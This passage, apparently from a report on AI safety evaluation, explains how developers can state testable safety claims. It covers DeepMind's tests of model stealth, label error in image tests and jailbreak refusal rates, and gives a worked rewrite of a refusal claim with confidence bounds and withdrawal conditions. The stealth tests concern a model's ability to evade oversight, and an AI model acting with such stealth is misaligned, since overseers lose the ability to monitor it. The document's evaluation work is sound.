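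The evidence for the number should come from checks like those above. Without them, tests may support only a much narrower claim. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

The number of misses a test can allow also depends on how accurately the images are labelled. Kläs and colleagues calculate that in a test of 100,000 images, the vehicle component must miss fewer than 149 signs to meet its target if the labels are perfect, but fewer than 64 if 0.1 per cent of them may be wrong.

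Finally, the developer should name the observations that would invalidate the claim. Barrett and colleagues found no such statement in DeepMind's case. They consider this a serious gap because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities the case assumes the model lacks.

### An overbroad claim rewritten

Published safety claims often leave out most of this information. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example "Constitutional AI produces refusal on 99% of jailbreak variants" and notes that developers typically withhold the set of jailbreaks and leave out the grading rules. Readers then cannot tell which variants the 99 per cent describes.

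The developer of the chat model might similarly write, "Our tests show that the model refuses harmful requests." Suppose the release has no tools, and the developer expects 60 per cent of harmful requests to come in English and 40 per cent in other languages. With some invented details about earlier tests, a claim that the evidence could support would be:

> This version of the model refused all 300 harmful English requests in a random sample from recent users of the previous model. At 95 per cent confidence, it fails on at most 1 per cent of such requests. English should account for 60 per cent of harmful requests in use. The model also refused all 30 harmful requests in a random sample from other languages. This puts the failure rate there below 10 per cent and the overall rate below 4.4 per cent, at about 90 per cent confidence. The developer believes that the rate in other languages is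 at most 5 per cent, which would put the overall rate at 2.6 per cent or less, because the previous model was tested in 20 randomly chosen languages and none had more than four times the English failure rate. The developer did not train the model on the test requests or on variations of them. The claim does not cover tool use or any single language other than English. The developer will withdraw it if the model or its instructions change, if English falls below half of harmful requests, or if the model fails on nine or more of 300 random harmful requests in other languages in any month.

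The 4.4 per cent doesn't depend on any similarity between English and other languages, so a reader who doubts the developer's belief can use it instead of the 2.6 per cent. Both figures still assume that the new model's users resemble the previous model's and that the graders catch every failure. The limit is nine failures because that many would raise the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate above 5 per cent. The bound is about 4.8 per cent with eight failures in 300 and about 5.2 per cent with nine, at which point the sample would no longer support the developer's assumption.
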